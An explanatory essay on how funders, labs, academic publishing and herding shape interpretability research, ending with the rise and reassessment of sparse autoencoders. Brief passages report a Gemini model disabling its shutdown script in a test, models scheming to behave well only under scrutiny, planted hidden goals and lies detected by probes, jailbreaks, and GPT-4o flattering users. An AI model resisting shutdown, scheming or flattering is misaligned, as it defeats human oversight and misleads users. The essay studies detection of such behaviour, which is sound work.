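# How Institutions and Funders Shape the Goals of AI Interpretability Research

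## The two goals of interpretability research and the institutions behind them

Interpretability research tries to explain why an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as it does, mostly by studying the calculations inside it. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write those calculations by hand. The model develops its own ways of solving problems during training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, admits in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these methods "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

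Researchers disagree about how much of a network's computation they need to understand. Some want a complete account. Others want tools for a particular problem, such as detecting when a model is lying, and will accept a partial account if the tool works. Evidence about what works partly explains which goal researchers choose. But they also depend on institutions for salaries, computers and access to models, and those institutions have their own goals.

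### Looking inside a network

A language model turns each piece of its input text into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through many layers. Each layer multiplies and adds, using parameters set during training, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them, but working out what they mean is difficult.

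The usual unit of meaning is the feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some property of the input. Olah (2023) gives an example in *Interpretability Dreams*: image-recognition networks reliably contain a detector for dog heads. Most neurons, the single numbers in the list, respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature gets its own direction, a fixed pattern across the list, and this works as long as only a few features are present at once. The concept of a feature is useful but not settled, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition.

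Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features without listing them in advance. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation list x as a weighted sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that direction. Training pushes the sum to match x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. A researcher then checks which texts activate each feature and tries to name it. One feature might be for elephants and another for words that begin with "e". Even in this toy case, the "begins with e" feature may wrongly stay at zero on the word "elephant" because the elephant feature already covers it.

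A probe, by contrast, starts with a property the researcher has already chosen. The researcher collects activations from pictures with and without dog heads and fits a simple classifier, typically w·x + b with a cut-off, to tell them apart. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they can mislead. Olah points out that the layer just before the dog-head detector contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that earlier layer will combine these features to detect a dog head, even though the network has not yet combined them.

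Steering changes activations instead of reading them. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations, or subtracts from them, while the model runs. In a small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a hint that the user meant harm. The researchers traced the drop to a single feature associated with refusal, and steering against it brought accuracy back to 93%.

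A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the same Claude model, describes a simple example. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas, which then lead to the answer, Austin.

All of these are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a test in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused between two instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. According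 to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), well-equipped black-box tools also beat white-box ones on a benchmark of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours.

### Full understanding and useful tools

The ambitious goal is a complete, or nearly complete, understanding of how a network computes. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, argues for this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) but grants that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding". Sharkey and colleagues' working definition is knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end.

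The pragmatic goal is to make measurable progress on a concrete safety problem. The Google DeepMind team of Nanda and colleagues adopted this goal during 2025. In their account, researchers pick a problem that matters for the arrival of very capable AI, then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the real problem. They try the simplest methods first and stop if reading the model's written reasoning is enough.

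Suppose that two groups, one of each persuasion, both ask whether a certain model is deceiving its users.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), written by the pragmatic group, who work mostly at the nonprofit FAR.AI, narrows the question by setting aside deceptive intent and looking only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model represents as false. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts in which the correct answer can generally be established from the conversation, for instance because a tool returned it, and trained probes to separate the false replies from the honest ones. To check a new transcript, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes." and then "No." as the model's reply, and compare the two probe scores.

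In the hardest test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. Only one had been given that goal in training, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest, but no reader could tell them apart from the text. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. In a separate test on agents with a secret side task, the best probe scored 98.7%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The best text-reading monitor scored 97.7% from the agents' actions alone, without seeing their reasoning, but it cost far more to run.

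These results are strong, but they answer a narrow question. A model that misleads with true statements would pass. Earlier probes also scored well before they disappointed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a set that scored between 0.96 and 0.999 (out of 1) but fired partly on conversations *about* deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes of this type did poorly across a wider range of deception datasets. This is the same problem as in Olah's dog snout example. FAR.AI responded with a larger and more varied training set, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

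The ambitious group would keep the question broad. Olah eventually wants to support claims of the form "a model will never lie", which cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers would break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions, a process that Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. For deception, they would find the features that carry what the model represents as true and those that govern what it outputs, then trace every connection between them. They would test the proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. With a complete list of features, they could search for any path that ends in a deliberate false statement. Olah calls this vague and highly speculative.

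Gao argues for trying anyway because of scheming, where a model behaves well only because it expects scrutiny. A schemer and an honest model may act identically in every test, so more behavioural evidence does little to tell them apart. He compares testing behaviour to debugging a program by printing scattered values, and understanding a model's internals to using a tool that shows the program's whole state.

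No ambitious group can yet answer the question for a large model. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so whatever the SAE left out evidently mattered. A well-known 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) and left other parts of the network unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, but in small models that it trained to be easy to interpret.

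### A range, with most work somewhere inside it

The two goals are the ends of a range. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a perfect answer to one question requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if the researcher settles for "much more reliable than a probe, but short of proof".

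In practice, projects mix the two goals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The training is meant to make activations readable in general, not to detect lying or any other particular danger. But Anthropic evaluated the method partly on a practical task, in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motive planted in a model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it, and the company has used the method in safety checks before releasing models. The explanations sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check findings by other means.

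### Who employs and pays the researchers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have the models, the computers and the most immediate need for answers. Anthropic says its interpretability team began by mapping internal mechanisms and now increasingly applies its methods to real models. Universities train most newcomers and promote people largely on published papers. Nonprofits such as FAR.AI and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, rely mainly on donations and grants. Startups have to find customers, investors or a buyer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with one of them, Goodfire. Philanthropic funders pay for work they think the market neglects. Government agencies fund research, write rules and, in the case of Britain's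 AI Security Institute, test models.

The institutions behind the two goals also work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, MIT, Tel Aviv University and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

### How an institution steers a goal

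Institutions decide which topics to fund, whom to hire, which results to reward, what access to grant and when they expect results. Each of these decisions can favour one goal over the other, even though institutions rarely tell researchers what to believe.

Funders shape research most directly by choosing its topic, since a grant for lie detectors pays for work on lie detectors. That choice need not favour the pragmatic side. The review for Schmidt Sciences, for example, has long sections on both reverse engineering and applications.

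Hiring shapes research goals more slowly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) advertised interpretability jobs and described the field as small but growing quickly. In a small field, a few openings at one employer can change what students think is worth learning.

Rewards can work against a goal that everyone says they share. Gao notes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests of a circuit, so progress means passing somewhat stricter tests than before. Few people want to write a paper about such progress, because the result may look no more impressive than an older one that passed looser tests.

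The questions a researcher can investigate depend on their access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working solely from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers who have only a report can test its argument but cannot examine the model's internals. Anthropic gave outsiders more access when it released its software for tracing circuits, for use on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

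Deadlines push research teams toward projects they can finish in time. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, once devoted to a long-term attempt at full understanding, now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That is enough time to build a good probe, but almost certainly not enough to produce a complete account of a frontier model.

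Any of these channels can change what a group works on, either by changing its members' minds or by changing who its members are. Suppose seven people on a team of ten want full understanding and three want tools, and two years later the numbers have reversed. If four people changed their minds, the field has four fewer ambitious researchers. The team would look the same from outside if those four had left for a university and been replaced by four pragmatists from elsewhere, but the balance across the field would not have changed. In an intermediate case, the four keep their convictions but build tools because the job now requires it, and they might go back to the older work if the terms changed.

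Telling these apart requires following individuals, and even then the order of events can be misleading. Bilal Chughtai was a lead author of the *Open Problems* review at Apollo Research in January 2025, and by December he had co-written Google DeepMind's pragmatic statement. He may have changed his mind, chosen an employer that suited views he already held, or done neither. Researchers' stated reasons help somewhat, though they often mix evidence with the employer's needs. Lindsey cites the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which would matter to a researcher anywhere. He also cites the need to investigate misconduct by AI systems, including Anthropic's own, and explain it to the public, a need that is greatest for the company that built them.

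## Academic publishing and the reward for novelty

University researchers can usually choose their own topics, and nobody expects a safety tool from them within 18 months. But they need publications to finish a doctorate, win grants and get hired, and reviewers want something new. This preference doesn't clearly favour either goal, since a new theory of how networks store information and a new lie detector are both novel. It does discourage researchers from repeating experiments, comparing methods with simpler ones, and putting old results through harder tests, although both goals depend on these checks.

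### Choosing a project

A doctoral student who wants to know what makes a language model refuse a harmful request could invent a new method for finding the circuit responsible. She could instead test whether a published circuit also explains refusals in four other models, or whether a sentence in the prompt controls refusals as well as changing the activations does. The second and third projects would teach other researchers a good deal, but only the first would give her a named method of her own.

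Personal taste may push researchers the same way. The Google DeepMind team that adopted the pragmatic goal in 2025 described a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own members, toward "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques. This is experienced researchers' account of their own habits, not a measurement. The bias suggests that academic publishing is only part of the cause, since the team works for a company and says it has a lot of autonomy there. The team also expects the field to do too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind.

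Leo Gao, on the ambitious side, worries about a different kind of neglected work. Suppose the student finds a circuit for refusals and tests it by switching off the rest of the network, replacing each activation outside the circuit with an average. If she averages only over refusal prompts, the replaced activations still carry information those prompts share, which the circuit can use. Averaging over the model's whole training text removes most of that information. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It swaps in activations from other inputs wherever her explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, then checks that the model still performs as well.

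A harder test makes a researcher's claim more trustworthy, but the main result of the paper is still that she found a circuit for refusals. That is why so few people want to write such papers. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls the solution "social", meaning that the field should value rigour much more. His own team averaged over the training text and did not attempt full causal scrubbing. It also had a result that was easier to admire, because its circuits were far smaller than the well-known one from 2022. Gao doesn't estimate how many rigorous papers go unwritten, and such an estimate would be hard to make.

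So the demand for novelty can hurt both pragmatic and ambitious researchers. A pragmatic researcher who finds that a prompt is enough has no new method to show, and an ambitious one who passes a harder test may have nothing that looks new.

### Peer review and missing baselines

If the student chooses the new method, she will probably send her paper to a large machine-learning conference, where competition has grown quickly. ICLR (2026), the International Conference on Learning Representations, received 19,525 submissions and accepted 27.4% of them, compared with 11,603 submissions and 32% a year earlier. For the 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. These figures cover all of machine learning and don't show what reviewers prefer, though a reviewer with four papers to judge can probably spot a new method faster than a missing comparison. Specialist workshops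 are easier to get into. BlackboxNLP (2025), a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, accepted 57 of 99 submissions, 28 of them as full papers.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) says that an interpretability paper can be accepted for methodological novelty alone, without showing an application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to beat its rivals on an established benchmark. Interpretability has no such agreed standard, and researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which the paper calls "grading on a curve". Eleven of the twelve co-authors work at universities, so they know the system well, but they offer no data on which papers reviewers reject.

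Orgad and colleagues offer firmer evidence that the missing comparisons matter. They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often beat interpretability methods. So the student's prompting experiment might well have shown that prompting worked better than her new method.

### Replication

An interpretability method can also fail a more basic check by producing an explanation for a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, collects such cases and compares them to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it ran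 many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

Interpretability methods often produce plausible results even on random networks. Probes recover information from them with high accuracy, SAEs find features that look meaningful, and circuit searches return circuits. In a small demonstration, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model, and a simple probe could still partly tell the positive sentences from the negative ones. A random network scrambles its input in a consistent way, so a probe can still detect traces of the words. It takes little extra work to run the same analysis on a random copy of the network and see how much better the trained one does. When the researchers did this for probes, some findings disappeared and the measured effects shrank substantially.

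The ambitious goal faces a further difficulty that a random copy can't fix. A network may contain several routes to the same answer, each sufficient on its own, so two researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour, and both circuits can pass. Exhaustive searches of toy networks have found many incompatible explanations of this kind. Repeating either experiment would only confirm its result, so researchers need new experiments that could tell the explanations apart.

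The field has previously adopted a method and checked it later. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) describe how researchers read attention weights as a ranking of the words that mattered to a model. However, the early models mixed information from different words before applying those weights.

These cases show how methods fail, but not what share of published results would fail too. Measuring that share would take systematic replication, which few venues want. BlackboxNLP's organisers set up a reproducibility challenge for 2026 partly because such checks "often lack an appropriate venue". They invited entrants to strengthen a published paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, or test its findings on other models and languages, and said negative results were welcome. They added that the aim was to enrich earlier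 work rather than question its validity, which may reflect how sensitive the subject is.

### Citations

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to interpretability papers after publication. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around ACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They defined interpretability broadly, to include general analysis of how models behave. The number of these papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period.

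Interpretability papers are also well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations came from outside the subfield. Many new methods built on interpretability results, but the most influential papers in other areas tended to cite those results without depending on them. An academic can therefore be cited often for work that changes little about how people build models.

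The same researchers surveyed 138 people in NLP, of whom 133 called interpretability work important. The most common reason, given by 90%, was to understand what models can and cannot do. Half mentioned making models more capable. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the average paper, while outsiders read mainly the famous ones. The survey is weak evidence about motives because the respondents were volunteers and they were asked why the work matters, not why they had picked their own projects.

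### Two communities and the job market

When the student looks for a job, it may matter which interpretability community she belongs to. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two. NLP researchers began publishing studies of the inner workings of language models around 2016, founded BlackboxNLP in 2018 and gained their own track at ACL in 2020. Also in 2020, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the most popular method at the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered to a decision.

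Olah and his collaborators turned to language models in 2021, and a new community formed around this work. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, and worried that AI might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 the community mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some members opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Sharing work informally let researchers post unfinished results without waiting for a reviewer to find them novel, but they also went without feedback from reviewers who knew the older literature.

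NLP researchers soon complained publicly that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. The complaint was justified, at least about random networks. By 2019, NLP researchers had reported that many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, and had proposed controls. Later work on SAEs ran into much the same problem. Researchers who don't know earlier work also make their methods look newer than they are, which may help them with reviewers who don't know that work either.

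Most of the NLP community eventually adopted the newcomers' label, "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this with some irony: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Charities had given millions for mechanistic research, and one professor remarked that it was the topic that most excited students before they started a doctorate. By then, whether work was called mechanistic often depended more on the author's social circle than on the method. For example, Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe write as participants, largely from the NLP side, and their evidence includes social media posts. They have no data on hiring, so claims about the label's effect on academic jobs rest on testimony.

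The communities have since moved closer together, though many mechanistic researchers still prefer general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops. One such workshop, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next one, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. They designed the next workshop's programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps.

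### The call for actionable interpretability

Since 2025, a group of mostly academic researchers has been trying to change what the field rewards. They held a workshop on "actionable interpretability" in summer 2025 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. For the second workshop, at COLM in October 2026, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) called for papers that "move beyond theoretical analysis" and show concrete improvements. Orgad and colleagues wrote the movement's main statement. Four of them had also worked on the citation study or the history of the two communities.

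They define interpretability work as actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade actionability on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly a paper specifies the action. The phrase "could inform safety research" scores low, and a full recipe scores high. Validation is how well the researchers have shown that the action works. In one of their best examples, researchers used concepts from inside AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI, to teach grandmasters new ideas.

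The student with the refusal circuit would have to say who could use it, perhaps an engineer whose model refuses too many harmless requests. She would then have to show that editing the circuit works better than a prompt or a little extra training, and that it doesn't affect the model's other abilities. These requirements resemble the Google DeepMind team's proxy tasks, but the movement has broader goals, which include better performance and better medical decisions as well as safety. It does not ask every paper to be actionable.

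Actionability is a hard standard to meet even for people who accept it. The 2025 workshop asked for actionable work, but at least one reviewer complained of too little actionability in 21.8% of the submitted papers. Some of the audience may not have fully accepted the standard either. According to an attendee's account, *is interpretability for control or for science*, a panellist who was asked how to interest outsiders in the field answered that anyone who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, although the whole panel then conceded that the matter was more complicated. The attendee thought the real shortage was of experts in other subjects. Eric Wong, an invited speaker, had relied on two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare to make his work useful.

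*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online essay, raises a blunter objection. Interpretability methods carry extra burdens that black-box methods avoid. If reviewers judge both by the same results, the work they accept will be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it explained anything. Orgad and colleagues partly answer this by also asking whether an explanation identifies the parts that cause a behaviour. But reviewers need longer to judge that than a benchmark score, so the objection has some force.

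### The case for curiosity

At the NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, gave the best-known academic reply to the pragmatic turn. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600, when artisans had learned to grind fine glass into spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used the same glass to build a better telescope, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary when they saw that it could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter.

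Bau doesn't reject applied work. His own lab studies lie detection, and he thinks the most important task is to help people learn from AI so that they keep understanding the world. But AI also gives scientists a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart, and he wants some of them to ask what thinking is even if the answer has no use. When a reader objected that Galileo was not idle, since he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his day, Bau agreed and revised the essay. The revision puts him closer to the pragmatists than the essay's title suggests. The Google DeepMind team also values curiosity, but wants researchers to stop exploring after a set period, often about two weeks, and test whether they have found anything. Orgad and colleagues also say they do not disagree with Bau. The dispute is mostly over how long researchers may go without a test and how many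 should work that way.

Christopher Potts, who teaches linguistics and computer science at Stanford, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. It defends the field against people who doubt it altogether. Some sceptics think that networks are too complex to explain. Potts answers that biologists study systems that nobody designed, and this doesn't seem to discourage them. Others say that AI is engineering and can do without theory, and he replies that structural engineers still need models of wind. Others see no practical gains, and he lists several. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, led to better designs for a rival type of language model. Research on how models keep track of word order helped them handle much longer texts. The last example relies on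 a definition of interpretability that includes almost any careful study of how a network behaves, which makes his claim easier to defend.

When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it through training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in either step. Potts conceded in August that he still had no safety success story to point to. Later that year, Anthropic analysed internal activations in a safety audit of Claude, which Orgad and colleagues count as a success. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and fund interpretability as a serious long-term investment.

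Even so, he largely wants the field to carry on in its "creative, chaotic" way. He suggests deeper theory, more study of things that people care about, a few more concrete improvements to models, and less dependence on AI safety as a justification. The last suggestion would take researchers away from the problems that the Google DeepMind team wants them to solve. He reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory also looked irrelevant until it was needed for modern encryption. Like Galileo's telescope, that example is a success. A university deciding how much undirected research to support would also need to know about the curious people who found nothing, who are much harder to count.

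## How researchers converge on one method: the case of sparse autoencoders

In 2024, much of the interpretability field was working on one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), even though researchers who follow their own curiosity might seem likely to spread out over many. By March 2025, a leading group suspected that the field had put too much into SAEs. Economists have a model of how sensible people can all make the same choice on very little evidence, and it explains part of what happened.

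### Information cascades

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in general terms. When the model is applied to research, groups decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each group first runs a private pilot experiment that gives the right answer with probability p, which is greater than one half. The group can see what earlier groups chose, but not their pilot results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

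Suppose the method is good and p is 0.6. The first group follows its own pilot, so it adopts with probability 0.6. The second group can infer the first pilot's result from that choice. If its own pilot agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both groups adopt, the third adopts even if its own pilot is unfavorable, because the first group's pilot was certainly favorable and the second's probably was. The third group is then in an information cascade, meaning that its choice no longer depends on its own information. The fourth group learns nothing new from that choice, so it adopts too, as does every later group.

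The first two groups both adopt with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, because the second adopts after a good pilot (0.6) or after a bad one and a lucky toss (0.2). They both reject with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which starts a cascade against the method. In the other 24% of cases they disagree, their evidence cancels, and the next two groups start afresh. The herd therefore settles on the right choice with probability 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%. For any p, the formula is:

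p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

A group that ignored everyone else would choose correctly 60% of the time. When a hundred groups each run a pilot, watching one another's choices improves this by about three percentage points. If they had shared their pilot results, the later groups would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

A respected leader can make the herd less accurate. If everyone knows that the first group's pilots are right 61% of the time, every later group defers to it, whatever its own pilot shows. The herd is then right 61% of the time instead of 63%. Cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the herd relies on a few early pilots, so one public result as good as a single pilot can lead later groups to use their own evidence again.

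Parts of this simple model fit a research field well. Other people often learn what a group is working on months before they see its results, and a rich lab with its own large models looks better informed than a university. Disappointing pilots often go unpublished. But researchers also publish data and code that let others judge a method for themselves. They can change their minds or split their time between methods, so a small shift in effort can reveal doubts that a yes-or-no choice would hide. Some evidence is also much stronger than a pilot that is right 60% of the time. According to *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (2020), people keep learning as long as there is always some chance that one of them will go against the herd. The model also assumes that a group gains nothing from using the same method as its neighbours, but research groups often do benefit from this.

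### The rise of SAEs

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied an SAE to a tiny one-layer language model. The SAE broke the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to name. A separate group, led by Hoagy Cunningham, reported similar findings at about the same time, so the early case for SAEs did not depend on one lab.

Other groups followed quickly. Neel Nanda published an open-source replication later that month, according to *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. The index also lists the March 2024 launches of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, and of a tool for displaying them. In its first progress update, a format inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were studying the basic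 science of SAEs and scaling them to larger models.

In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 followed in June. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

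In much of the follow-up work, researchers tried to build better SAEs, for example by changing how they limit the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and keeps only the features that exceed theirs. Researchers judged these designs largely by their reconstruction error, the gap between the rebuilt activations and the originals, at a given level of sparsity.

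It is hard to say how many papers this produced. For *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the main archive of language-processing papers, supplemented by arXiv and other collections. From 199 records they kept 138 studies: 1 from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn against reading this as a growth curve, since they selected the papers and counted a 2024 preprint that came out at a conference in 2025 under 2025. Other databases give quite different counts. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a Scopus search for the whole of "mechanistic interpretability" found 9 publications in 2023 and only 23 in 2024. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on SAEs and related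 methods.

### Tests against simple methods

The reassessment had begun by December 2024, when Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave a talk on the evidence for SAEs and on their biggest problems (Nanda, 2024, in *Sparse Autoencoders*). The following month, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with much simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models.

AxBench sampled 500 concepts for each layer it studied from the labels that Neuronpedia attaches to SAE features. For each concept, another AI model wrote 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were meant to mislead by using a related word in a different sense. In the detection test, a method had to pick out the texts that contained the concept. In the steering test, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary requests.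 An AI judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

| Method in the test by Wu and colleagues | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA, a cheap form) | not tested | 0.615 |
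| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is about as simple as a white-box method can be. The researcher averages the activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues had their own method to promote, but the simplest baselines are enough to make their case. Counting words detected concepts far better than the labelled SAE features did, and telling the model what to write about steered it more than five times as well as those features.

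The SAE features were better at detecting concepts than their labels suggested. When the researchers used the training examples to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels, which AI models write, tend to pick out single words instead of broader ideas. Choosing features this way made no difference to steering.

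In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better probes under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. On average, the SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and adding them to a set of standard probes brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers recall that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

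On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published its own test in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, even when those users disguised a request with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. They expected SAEs to do well. An ordinary "dense" probe uses the whole activation list and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less prone to this and should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

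They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts similar to the training data, but it did clearly worse than the dense probes on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

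The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. These probes did worse on the unfamiliar prompts too, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues could not tell why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the dense probe was combining many other concepts and the SAE was working as intended.

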